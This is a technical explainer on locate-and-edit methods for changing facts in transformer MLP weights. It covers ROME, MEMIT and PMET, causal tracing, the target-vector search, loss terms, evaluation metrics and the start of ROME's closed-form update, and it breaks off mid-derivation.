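# Editing facts in transformer MLP layers: the Optimization and Spread stages of locate-and-edit methods

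## What is a locate-and-edit method?

A locate-and-edit method changes a fact in a trained language model by altering a few of its weight matrices, without retraining it. Researchers first find the layers that recall the fact, then compute a change to their weights that makes the model give a new answer. The approach began with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME writes one fact at a time, while its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, can write thousands at once.

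Editing is useful in practice because facts go out of date and retraining a large model is expensive. ROME, however, was built to test an idea about where a model stores its facts, not as a practical way to update models at scale. Other ways to edit a model include fine-tuning it on the new sentence, training a second network to predict the weight change (as MEND does), and leaving the weights alone and looking up the edits in a separate store.

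### A fact as a triple

*Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates editing with an example from a standard test set, which changes "The iPad is produced by Apple" to "The iPad is produced by Honda." Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (iPad, produced by, Apple). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object o with a new object o\*, in this case Honda. To query the fact, one gives the model a prompt that stops just before the object ("The iPad is produced by") and looks at the probabilities it assigns to the next word.

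Teaching a model a falsehood makes for a cleaner test, because an unedited model rarely gives Honda a high probability. If Honda is the most probable answer after the edit, the edit almost certainly caused that.

The triple is a narrow, directional format. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", the ROME paper, found that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same fact stated in reverse, so changing both takes two edits. By the same logic, a model edited to say that Honda makes the iPad may still omit the iPad when asked what Honda makes.

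### The residual stream and the MLP

A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, the hidden state. The hidden state passes up through a stack of layers, each with two modules. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token's vector alone. Neither module overwrites the hidden state; each adds its output to it. For a given token at layer $l$:

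$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $a^l$ is the attention output and $m^l$ the MLP output. Follow this from the bottom of the stack to layer $L$ and the hidden state turns out to be one long sum, the token's initial vector plus everything that every module has added so far. This running sum is the residual stream. It matters for editing because a later layer reads only the total. A change to the total can come from one MLP or from small contributions by several.

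The MLP itself consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

$$m^{l} = W_{out}\,\sigma\big(W_{in}\,\gamma(\cdot)\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the incoming vector, $W_{in}$ expands it (typically to four times its dimension), $\sigma$ suppresses some of the entries, and $W_{out}$ brings the result back to the original dimension. Locate-and-edit methods change only $W_{out}$, written as $W$ from here on. The vector that enters $W$ at the subject's last token is the key, $k$, and the vector that comes out is the value, $v$.

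These methods take the key at the subject's last token because a GPT-style model processes text from left to right, and that is the first position where the whole name is available to it. At that position in this prompt, the model has not yet reached the words "is produced by". The key can therefore identify the iPad but not the relation being asked about, so the value has to contain whatever the layer retrieves about iPads in general. Some papers describe this loosely. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024), for instance, describes keys as encoding subject and relation together, which cannot be literally true of a prompt where the relation comes second.

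### The second matrix as a memory

Multiplying a key by a matrix to get a value is an old model of memory, the linear associative memory that Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described in 1972. Suppose the keys $k_1, k_2, \dots$ all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Then the matrix

$$W = v_1k_1^{T} + v_2k_2^{T} + \dots$$

stores every pair perfectly. Multiply it by $k_2$ and every term vanishes except the one that returns $v_2$.

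Real keys overlap, and a model has far more of them than a vector has dimensions, so no matrix can return every value exactly. At best, it can keep the total squared error small, so we write $Wk \approx v$ rather than $Wk = v$. Overlap also complicates editing, because if the keys for "iPhone" and "iPad" point in nearly the same direction, a simple change to the value returned for one will also change the value returned for the other.

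MEMIT's derivation assumes that pretraining left $W$ at the least-squares optimum for some unknown set of keys and values, although $W$ was not explicitly trained to be such a memory. The resulting edits work, which makes the assumption useful but doesn't show that it is true.

"Key" and "value" have different meanings in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). There, each neuron has its own fixed key, a row of the first matrix that responds to some pattern in the text, and its own fixed value, a row of the second matrix. The MLP's output is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly its neuron fires. The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students look at the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as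 phrases ending in "substitutes" or passages about television shows.

In ROME's view a key is not a weight at all. It is the whole pattern of neuron activations that one input produces, and the value is the whole output. Both views describe the same multiplication, but ROME's does not need any single neuron to stand for the iPad. Some of the per-neuron results point in this direction too: Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and that in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of the individual neurons' predictions. Usage remains mixed. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the activations as keys but keeps one value per neuron. (The keys and values inside attention modules are a different thing again.)

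### Causal tracing

A large model has dozens of MLPs, so an editor has to choose among them. ROME's authors did this with causal tracing, which measures how much each internal vector contributes to the right answer. For the iPad prompt, it takes three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The experimenter records every hidden state and the probability of "Apple".
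2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell which product the prompt is about, and the probability of "Apple" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the experimenter puts the clean hidden state back and lets the model compute the rest. If "Apple" recovers, that state carried information that the answer depends on.

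The third run is repeated for every combination of token and layer. The total effect is the drop in probability from the clean run to the corrupted run, and a state's indirect effect is the part of that drop that restoring the state reverses.

Meng and colleagues ran this on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, using 1,000 facts that it knew. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted one, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. As expected, some of the strongest states were in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its prediction. The new finding was a second site in the middle layers, at the subject's last token. Restoring a single hidden state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, close to half of the total effect.

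A hidden state mixes contributions from attention and MLPs, so the two kinds of module were also restored separately. At the subject's last token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. Each figure comes from restoring a module's outputs in ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring its output in a single layer had almost no effect. The results therefore suggest that a group of middle-layer MLPs is involved, but they provide little evidence about any particular one.

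A further experiment froze the MLPs at the subject's last token in their corrupted state. Restoring a clean hidden state in the lowest layers then no longer helped recover the correct answer, while restoring one in a higher layer helped about as much as before. Freezing the attention modules instead did not produce this difference between layers. The authors concluded that the middle MLPs retrieve stored facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

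For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues repeated the tracing on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using 501 facts. Freezing the MLPs made the largest difference in layers 3 to 8, so they chose these as the edited layers. The edited layers vary by model. Fang and colleagues edit layers 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL and layers 4 to 8 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

These findings are averages, and individual facts can differ from them. When GPT-2 XL places the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo, the word "Electric" hardly matters because the model has already retrieved the relevant information at "Mitsubishi". Tracing also may not show where to edit. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) recounts that Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that edits often work equally well at layers that tracing does not highlight.

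### The two stages of an edit

After the layers are chosen, the Optimization stage looks for a vector that would make the model output the new fact. With all the weights frozen, a gradient search adjusts a vector that replaces the one the model computes at the last token of "iPad", until the model continues the prompt with "Honda". The resulting target vector is written $v^*$ in ROME and $z$ in MEMIT. The model itself is still unchanged, so it outputs "Honda" only while the vector is inserted by hand.

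The Spread stage then changes $W$ so that the model produces the target vector on its own. This stage also needs a key, which *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out can be read directly from the subject, without a search. A formula gives the weight change that moves the output for the iPad's key towards the target while changing the outputs for a large sample of keys from ordinary text as little as possible. These preserved keys represent everything the edit should leave alone.

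The names of the stages come from Baghel and colleagues. "Spread" suits MEMIT, which divides the change among several layers, better than ROME, which changes only one. In *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term "target construction" and reserve "backward spreading" for distributing the target among the layers. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) describes MEMIT as constructing a target hidden state and then applying a parameter update, while *MetaKE* (2026) calls the two stages upstream and downstream optimization. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes two steps, which can be misleading because its first step is finding the layers and its second is the entire edit.

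Two later methods keep both stages, but PMET (Li et al., 2023) changes the search and AlphaEdit changes the weight update.

| Method | What the Optimization stage searches for | Which weights the Spread stage changes |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | The MLP output at one middle layer | $W$ in that layer |
| MEMIT | The hidden state at the last edited layer | $W$ in every edited layer |
| PMET | The attention output and the MLP output at the last edited layer, of which it keeps only the MLP part | $W$ in every edited layer |
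| AlphaEdit | The hidden state at the last edited layer, as in MEMIT | $W$ in every edited layer, after filtering out changes that would affect the preserved keys |

Li and colleagues describe ROME as optimizing the hidden state of the whole layer, but in ROME's equations, the target replaces the MLP output. The table follows ROME's equations.

### Measuring an edit

Nearly every paper reports three scores. Efficacy measures whether the edit works on its own prompt, for example whether the model now continues "The iPad is produced by" with "Honda". Generalization measures whether the edit also works on paraphrases, such as "The company that makes the iPad is". Specificity measures whether other facts are unchanged. The hardest cases are neighbours, which are subjects that share the relation and the old object. For example, the model should still name Apple as the producer of the iPhone 11.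 Baghel and colleagues call a failure of efficacy an UnderEdit and a change to a neighbour an OverEdit.

Papers often combine efficacy, generalization and specificity into one score, their harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one of them is low. In ROME's tests of single edits on GPT-2 XL, plain fine-tuning scored 100% on efficacy and 87.9% on generalization but only 40.4% on specificity, for a combined score of 65.1. ROME scored 100%, 96.4% and 75.4%, for a combined score of 89.2.

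Each score comes in two versions. "Success" requires the new object to be more probable than the old one, while "accuracy" requires it to be the model's top prediction. Suppose an edit changes the iPad's maker from Apple to Honda, and the edited model gives Honda 3%, Apple 2% and Sony 20%. The edit counts as a success but not as accurate, because the top prediction is Sony. For specificity, the old object must be more probable than the new one for success, and must be the top prediction for accuracy.

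Baghel and colleagues report both scores. After MEMIT wrote 1,000 facts into GPT-2 XL, efficacy was 92.67% by success and 79.00% by accuracy. On paraphrases, which test generalization, the figures were 65.67% and 22.00%, so many tests counted as successes even though the model did not produce the new answer. After they applied ROME 1,000 times in a row to the same model, specificity was 92% by success and 0% by accuracy. The model had broken down, and its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, had risen from about 55 to about 7,000. The success score can stay high in a broken model because it only requires the model to rank Apple above Honda, even slightly. The score also starts well above zero, since unedited GPT-2 XL already prefers the false object in 22.2% of the test cases used in the ROME paper.

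Those cases come from CounterFact, the dataset released with ROME and the source of the iPad example. It holds 21,919 records, each with one false statement to write into the model, two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbours. One record changes the American football player Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender. One of its paraphrases puts an unrelated sentence about the Indomalayan realm before the question, to test whether the edit still works in a different context. The neighbour prompts are about other linebackers, such as Clay Matthews Jr. Researchers usually report success rates on CounterFact, and they also check whether the edited model's text is repetitive and whether it fits the new fact.

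The other common dataset is zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction), a set of questions and answers that Levy and colleagues published in 2017 for a different purpose. Editing papers report accuracy on it, so an efficacy of 95% on zsRE is a stronger result than the same figure on CounterFact. However, the edits are more plausible, since Meng and colleagues used zsRE to test whether MEMIT can add correct facts. zsRE tests specificity poorly, because each record checks only one unrelated fact, drawn from a very large pool, while an edit mostly damages closely related facts. In ROME's comparison on GPT-2 XL, the unedited model scored 24.2% on zsRE specificity, and all seven edited versions (the baselines and ROME) scored between 23.2% and 24.9%. These included fine-tuning, which got most of the neighbouring facts wrong on CounterFact.

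## How does the Optimization stage find a target vector?

For the iPad edit, the Optimization stage has to find a vector that makes the frozen model answer "Honda". Nobody knows how a middle layer represents "made by Honda", so the vector can't be written down directly. But a candidate is easy to test by putting it in place, running the remaining layers and reading off the probability of "Honda". Those layers are differentiable, so backpropagation also gives the direction in which to change the candidate to make "Honda" more likely.

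### The search, step by step

The file *compute v* runs this search in a version of ROME written for EasyEdit, a public toolkit of editing methods. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the weights and create a correction vector $\delta$, which starts at zero.
2. Run the model on the prompt. At the chosen layer, add $\delta$ to the vector at the subject's last token.
3. Let the later layers finish the computation, then calculate a loss that is low when the new object is likely.
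4. Backpropagate the loss to $\delta$ and change $\delta$ by one step of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.
5. If $\delta$ is now longer than a fixed limit, scale it back to the limit.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the loss falls below 0.05 or the steps run out.

The target vector is the original vector plus the final $\delta$. (The last pass only measures the loss, so a search of 20 steps changes $\delta$ at most 19 times.)

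*Suggestions for PMET Method on Llama* (Lut-hub, 2024), a note to EasyEdit's developers, includes the first few lines printed by a MEMIT search on Llama 2. The edit was meant to make the model answer "German" when asked for the native language of Christiane Cohendy. The probability of "German" started at 0.22% and rose to 1.3% after one change to $\delta$, 4.4% after two, and 8.0% after three.

Lut-hub was reporting a bug in the toolkit's version of PMET. The tokenizer put a start-of-text marker in front of the new object, and the program then attached that marker to the end of the question. The search was therefore trying to make "German" likely after the question and the marker. The starting probability was about a hundred times lower than in the MEMIT run, and after three changes it had reached only 0.13%. A search like this raises the probability of one exact sequence of tokens after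 another, without using the fact behind the prompt, so a stray token makes the problem different and harder.

### ROME's loss

The loss in step 3 decides what kind of vector comes out. Meng and colleagues define it for ROME as a sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_{z}\big[o^{*}\mid x_j+p\big]\;+\;\lambda_{KL}\,D_{KL}\Big(P_{z}\big[x\mid p'\big]\,\Big\|\,P\big[x\mid p'\big]\Big)$$

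Here $z$ is the candidate vector, $P$ gives the unmodified model's probabilities, and $P_z$ gives its probabilities when $z$ replaces the MLP output at the subject's last token. The prompt $p$ is "The iPad is produced by", each $x_j$ is a short random text placed before it, and $p'$ is the prompt "The iPad is a". The target $v^*$ is the $z$ with the lowest loss.

The first part of the loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the new object. It is 4.6 when the model gives "Honda" a probability of 1%, 0.69 at 50%, and 0.05 at 95%, so most of the reduction comes from making a very unlikely object fairly likely. ROME stops searching at 0.05 if the other part of the loss is close to zero. When the new object consists of several tokens, as with "University of Michigan", *compute v* adds all but the last token to the prompt and averages the loss over the object's tokens.

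The optimization uses random prefixes because "iPad" won't always be at the start of the text. Attention mixes earlier words into the hidden state at "iPad", so a vector tuned on the bare prompt might work only when nothing comes before it. Averaging over many prefixes favours a vector that works after most of them. The model generates the prefixes itself. The main text of the ROME paper reports 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but its appendix lists ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10 tokens. The MEMIT paper lists the same numbers as the appendix when it describes ROME.

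Without prefixes, ROME's combined score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1. Adding ten prefixes of 50 tokens gave 89.3, and using sixty short ones gave 89.2, so a small number of short prefixes seems to be enough. These figures don't isolate the prefixes' effect on the target, because ROME also averages the key over prefixes. Meng and colleagues report the comparison as a test of how to choose the key.

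The program differs slightly from the equation. The equation replaces the MLP output after every prefix with the same vector $z$. In *compute v*, the program adds the same $\delta$ to the MLP output, which varies with the prefix. It builds a single target only at the end, from the output recorded on the first prompt. So after the other prefixes, the search tested vectors close to the final target but not the target itself.

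### The KL term

A vector that makes the model treat the iPad as a car would satisfy the first part of the loss, because Honda produces cars. The second part is meant to prevent this problem, which Meng and colleagues call essence drift. In a clear example from their generated text, GPT-2 XL described Liberty Island as a university campus after constrained fine-tuning changed the island's location to Scotland.

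The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose that only two words could follow "The iPad is a", and that the original model gives "tablet" 99% and "car" 1%. With the candidate vector in place, these become 80% and 20%. The divergence is then $0.8\log(0.80/0.99)+0.2\log(0.20/0.01)$, or about 0.43. With the two distributions swapped, it would be only 0.18. ROME puts the altered model first, which is the stricter order for this purpose because it heavily penalises raising the probability of words to which the original model gave very low probability.

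How strongly the KL term limits drift depends on its weight. The MEMIT paper lists a KL factor of 0.0625 among ROME's default settings for GPT-J. At that weight, the shift from tablet towards car in the example adds less than 0.03 to the loss. Raising the probability of "Honda" from 90% to about 92.4% would offset this. The term therefore discourages drift but doesn't rule it out. In one published example, after ROME changed the creator of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL sometimes stopped describing it as a game. GPT-J kept the game's identity better, and Meng and colleagues thought its larger capacity might be the reason.

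The ROME paper lists a KL factor of 100 for its own experiments, which is 1,600 times as large. That is hard to reconcile with the other settings, because a divergence of just 0.0005 would be enough to keep the loss at 0.05, where the search is supposed to stop. A misprint seems more likely than a real difference of that size.

In the program, *compute v* also measures the divergence at the last token of "iPad", where it inserts the vector. One would expect it to use the end of the prompt "The iPad is a", where the next word would identify what kind of thing an iPad is. A left-to-right model has not yet processed "is a" when it makes predictions at the name, so those words don't affect the result. In this version, the term therefore limits changes to the model's prediction of the word after the name. That prediction does reflect something about the subject, since different words tend to follow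 a company name and a river, but it is a less direct check on how the model classifies an iPad.

### Limits on length

Neither part of ROME's published loss limits how far the target may be from the original vector. A longer vector might raise the probability of "Honda" from 95% to 99% and on towards 100%, lowering the loss slightly each time, but the Spread stage would then have to change the weights more. The programs limit $\delta$ with weight decay, a small penalty that grows with the length of $\delta$, and with the norm limit in step 5, which is a fixed fraction or multiple of the original vector's length. ROME also stops early once the loss is low enough, which matters for models that receive many edits in succession.

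The settings vary with the model as well as the method:

| Method and model | Steps | Learning rate | KL factor | Longest $\delta$ allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 20 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | Not stated |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 25 | 0.5 | Not stated | 3/4 of the hidden state's length |
| MEMIT, GPT-NeoX | 20 | 0.5 | Not stated | 3/10 of the hidden state's length |
| PMET, GPT-J (CounterFact) | 30 | 0.2 | Between 0 and 1 | 3/4 of each module's output |
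| PMET, GPT-NeoX | 30 | 0.5 | Between 0 and 1 | 4/5 of each module's output |

GPT-NeoX is a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family as GPT-J.

The norm limit probably takes effect from the first step of the search. Adam's first step moves every coordinate by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.5 and the 4,096 coordinates of a GPT-J hidden state, that step has a length of about 32, and if that exceeds the limit, the program shortens $\delta$ at once. Lut-hub's printout of the MEMIT search on Llama 2 is consistent with this. The weight-decay penalty goes from zero to 0.033 after the first change and then stays there, as it would if $\delta$ had reached its maximum length immediately. From then on, the search can change the vector's direction but not increase its length, and the learning rate mostly controls how fast the direction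 changes.

### MEMIT's version, and whether it has a KL term

MEMIT searches for a hidden state instead of an MLP output, and it does so at the last of the edited layers, $L$. In GPT-J that is layer 8. Meng and colleagues write the target for one fact as

$$z=h^{L}+\arg\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_{h^{L}+\delta}\big[o^{*}\mid x_j+p\big]$$

where $P_{h^L+\delta}$ gives the model's probabilities after adding $\delta$ to the hidden state at the subject's last token.

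Adding $\delta$ to the MLP output of layer 8 gives the later layers exactly the same input as adding it to the hidden state after layer 8. The choice only affects what the Spread stage has to reproduce, because an MLP output comes from one matrix, while every edited layer can contribute to a change in the hidden state. MEMIT needs only one search per fact to find this change. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the difference between the target and the current state at layer $L$ also fixes the direction of the change in all the edited layers below, though its size varies by layer.

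The equation above has no KL term, and the MEMIT paper gives no KL factor in its settings, but later papers attribute one to the method. For example, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists a KL factor of 0.0625 and a weight decay of 0.5 among the original MEMIT settings for GPT-J, along with the 25 steps and the limit of 3/4 that the MEMIT paper does give.

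The code that people run matches the later papers. MEMIT as EasyEdit implements it has a KL term, and the published equation describes only the main part of the loss. In Lut-hub's printout, each line of the MEMIT search splits the loss into three unlabelled numbers, such as 4.531 = 4.399 + 0.099 + 0.033. *compute v* prints its loss in the same format, where the three numbers are the negative log-likelihood, the KL term and the weight decay. The middle number also behaves as a KL term should. It is zero on the first line, when $\delta$ is zero and the altered model is identical to the original, and then rises to 0.099, 0.231 and 0.240 as $\delta$ changes.

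The printout also suggests that the term restrains the search only weakly. If the factor was 0.0625 in that run too, a value of 0.240 means a divergence of about 3.8, almost nine times that of the tablet-and-car example. After only three changes, the model's prediction for the word after the name was very different. The search still moved in this direction because the negative log-likelihood fell by almost 4 over the same steps, which far outweighed the 0.240 from the term.

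### PMET's joint search

Li and colleagues objected to MEMIT's choice of target. A hidden state contains whatever the attention module and earlier layers have put there, and an editor who uses it to update an MLP may be asking the MLP to store information that has nothing to do with it. They proposed to search for the MLP output directly. When they tried this, however, the search occasionally got stuck and could not make the new object likely. PMET therefore searches for two vectors at once. It adds $\delta^a$ to the attention output and $\delta^m$ to the MLP output at the last edited layer, and minimises

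$$\mu\,D_{KL}\Big(P_{\delta}\big[y\mid p'\big]\,\Big\|\,P\big[y\mid p'\big]\Big)+\varphi\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_{\delta}\big[o^{*}\mid x_j+p\big]$$

where $P_\delta$ gives the probabilities with both corrections in place, and $\mu$ and $\varphi$ set the balance between preserving and memorising. It then discards the attention part. Only the original MLP output plus $\delta^m$ goes on to the Spread stage.

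PMET also shifts that balance during the search. It starts with $\varphi=1$ and $\mu$ between 0 and 1. Once the new object is as likely as the search can make it, $\varphi$ drops to 0.1, and the search continues until the KL divergence is below 0.01. This second phase focuses on preservation, whereas ROME only adds a small penalty. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) simplified the scheme, running PMET on Llama 3 and Mistral with a fixed KL factor of 1 and a likelihood factor of 2. This still gives the KL term eight times the relative weight it has in ROME on GPT-J.

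Li and colleagues discard the attention half of what the search found because they concluded that attention modules mainly hold general patterns for extracting knowledge, which a new fact should not disturb. They ran 1,209 factual statements through GPT-J and compared the last token's vector before and after each module, both directly and by the 50 vocabulary words closest to it. After about layer 15, the MLP's vectors settled in a steady direction, while the attention vectors kept changing. This similarity measure is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. They later tested the question more directly by also updating the attention weights while writing 10,000 facts. Generalization rose from 92.8% to 93.5%, but specificity fell from 71.4% to 68.6%.

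Their explanation for the stuck searches is less convincing. They put it down to the limited space of MLP outputs, and say that the attention vector widens it. But in GPT-J the two modules of a layer work side by side, and their outputs simply add up. Any change to the hidden state that $\delta^a$ and $\delta^m$ produce together, a longer $\delta^m$ could produce alone. What the second vector does add is length. PMET limits each correction to 3/4 of the output it modifies, so two corrections can move the hidden state further than one. The searches may have got stuck on the norm limit. (In models such as Llama, where the attention output feeds into the MLP of the same layer, the two corrections are not interchangeable in this way.)

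If that is right, discarding $\delta^a$ has a drawback. The search finds two corrections that together make the model output "Honda", but the loss doesn't ensure that $\delta^m$ is enough by itself. The results on CounterFact are mixed, which is consistent with this drawback. Compared with a search for $\delta^m$ alone, the joint search raised generalization from 89.0% to 92.8% at 10,000 edits and left specificity almost unchanged. At 1,000 edits, it lowered generalization slightly, from 96.6% to 96.1%, and raised specificity by one point. The joint search therefore seems to help mainly with very large batches.

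PMET's overall lead over MEMIT is also weak evidence that its target is better. At 10,000 edits, PMET had higher generalization (92.8% against 88.6%) but lower specificity (71.4% against 73.7%). PMET also changes how the Spread stage divides the target among the layers, giving larger shares to the earlier ones. When Li and colleagues used MEMIT's division with PMET's target, generalization fell to 78.4%, well below MEMIT's, and specificity rose to 77.3%. Some other settings differed between the two methods, so the comparison isn't exact, but PMET's target seems to produce a weaker edit than MEMIT's, and the larger shares seem to compensate.

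### Targets for long answers

All these losses were designed for answers of a few words. A single vector at the subject's last token has to make every token of the answer likely, which gets harder as the answer grows. If the new object were a paragraph, one vector near the start of the text would have to hold the content of the whole paragraph.

AnyEdit (2025) cuts a long answer into windows and finds a target vector for each one. The prompt for a later window includes the earlier windows, and the target is at a token within that text instead of at the subject. Each vector then only has to make the model produce a short part of the answer. However, AnyEdit finds the first window's target without considering the later windows. μKE (2025) nests the windows so that the loss for an early target also includes later parts of the answer. Both methods partly depart from the idea that a fact is stored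 under its subject, because most of their targets belong to positions in a particular text.

### The cost of ten thousand targets

The search is the slow part of an edit. Each step runs several versions of the prompt through the model and backpropagates to $\delta$, and MEMIT takes up to 25 steps per fact. For 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues measured 6.54 hours for the targets, or about 2.4 seconds each, and 0.90 hours for the weight updates. ROME took 12.29 hours for the same 10,000 facts, or about 4 seconds each.

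MEMIT spends most of its time running the searches one after another, but with enough hardware they could run in parallel. It finds all its targets on the unedited model, so no search depends on the result of another. Users can also store the targets and reuse them when trying different settings for the Spread stage. ROME can't do either, because it writes each fact into the weights before starting on the next, so each new search runs on a slightly different model.

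These hours don't include a separate preparation for the Spread stage, which takes 36 hours for GPT-J on a single GPU, according to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* by Gupta, Lu and colleagues. An editor does this preparation only once per model but has to find a new target for every new fact.

### What the loss leaves out

Only the negative log-likelihood term trains the vector to encode the new fact. The prefixes serve the same purpose by making the fact hold in more contexts. The KL term, the weight decay and the norm limit are meant to preserve old knowledge about the subject of the edit. The KL term penalises changes to one prediction about the iPad, and the other two keep the iPad's vector close to its original value. The loss doesn't measure whether other facts about the iPad, such as its release year, are preserved, so such a fact survives only if it happens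 to depend on parts of the vector that the search didn't change.

The calculation doesn't include other subjects. The search inserts its vector only where the prompt mentions the iPad. A prompt about the iPhone 11 would run exactly as before, so a target cannot damage the iPhone's facts while the weights are frozen. Any damage comes when the Spread stage changes a matrix that both products share. Some later methods try to prevent this damage by changing the target. For example, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) restrict both the key and the target to directions they find relevant to the edit.

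MEMIT also searches for each fact's target without taking account of the other facts in the batch, which causes a problem when two of them concern the same subject. Suppose a batch changes both the maker of the iPad and the year it came out. MEMIT allows this because it excludes only edits that give two answers to the same question. One search finds a target that makes the model output "Honda", and the other finds a target for the new year, each as if it were the only edit. But MEMIT computes the key from the subject and its random prefixes, without the relation, so the two facts share one key. A matrix can return only one value for a key, and the least-squares solution pulls that value toward a point between the two targets. CounterFact has about 1,500 more records than subjects, so large batches from it can contain such pairs.

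Finally, the search can pick any vector within the norm limit, without considering how easily the MLPs could be made to produce it. The limit helps a little, because a smaller change generally needs a smaller weight update. But two changes of the same length can disturb other facts by very different amounts, depending on how much the subject's key overlaps with other keys. This need not prevent a single edit, because ROME's formula can always make one matrix return one target exactly. MEMIT has to fit thousands of targets into the same few matrices, so the edited weights may produce only an approximation of each one.

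## How does the Spread stage write the target into one weight matrix?

When the Optimization stage ends, the editor has a target $v^*$ for the iPad, but the matrix $W$ still maps the iPad's key $k$ to the old value $Wk$. The difference is the residual, $r=v^*-Wk$. The Spread stage adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $W$ so that $\Delta k$ supplies all or most of this residual.

Finding a matrix that does this is easy. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so each row of $\Delta$ has 6,400 numbers and only one equation to satisfy. The hard part is choosing a matrix that also changes little else.

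### The preservation-memorization objective

ROME and MEMIT look like different algorithms, but Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed that they share an objective with two parts. Preservation means that the outputs for the preserved keys stay where they were. Memorization means that the new keys lead to their targets. With the preserved keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K_0$, the preservation error is

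$$\|(W+\Delta)K_0-WK_0\|_F^2=\|\Delta K_0\|_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared changes in all the outputs for those keys. Both methods keep this error low. They differ in how strictly they treat memorization:

$$\text{ROME:}\quad \min_{\Delta}\;\|\Delta K_0\|_F^2\quad\text{such that}\quad (W+\Delta)k=v^*$$

$$\text{MEMIT:}\quad \min_{\Delta}\;\lambda\,\|\Delta K_0\|_F^2+\|(W+\Delta)K_1-V_1\|_F^2$$

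Here $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and targets of every edit in the batch, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily changes to old outputs are weighted relative to errors in new ones. ROME must match its target exactly, while MEMIT can miss each target slightly if that reduces the changes to old outputs enough. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, a 2026 paper on editing over long periods, describes ROME as a hard write with soft preservation. AlphaEdit is the reverse, a soft write with hard preservation, because it first rules out changes that would affect the preserved keys.

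This formulation also doesn't need the assumption that pretraining left $W$ at a least-squares optimum. If the assumption holds, adding $\Delta$ raises the error on the stored facts by exactly $\|\Delta K_0\|_F^2$, so the original derivations lead to the same solution. But Gupta and colleagues' version only compares the outputs before and after the edit, so its solution changes the preserved outputs least even if $W$ was never an associative memory.

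### ROME's exact update

ROME's problem is least squares with one equality constraint, which has a textbook solution. Attach a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ to the constraint $\Delta k=r$ and set the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero:

$$\Delta C=\Lambda k^{T},\qquad C=K_0K_0^{T}$$

$C$ is the key covariance. If it has an inverse, then $\Delta=\Lambda k^TC^{-1}$. Putting this into the constraint gives $\Lambda\,(k^TC^{-1}k)=r$, and since the bracket is just a number, one can divide by it:

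$$\Delta_{\text{ROME}}=\frac{r\,k^{T}C^{-1}}{k^{T}C^{-1}k}$$

A small example shows what $C$ does. Suppose keys and values have two entries each, and $W$ is the identity matrix, so it returns every key unchanged. Four preserved keys equal $(1,0)$ and a fifth equals $(0,1)$, so $C=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. The subject's key is $k=(1,1)$ and the target is $(1,3)$. $W$ currently returns $(1,1)$ for $k$, so $r=(0,2)$.

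Then $C^{-1}k=(0.25,\,1)$ and $k^TC^{-1}k=1.25$. Dividing the first by the second gives $(0.2,\,0.8)$, and multiplying by $r$ gives

$$\Delta_{\text{ROME}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.4&1.6\end{pmatrix}$$

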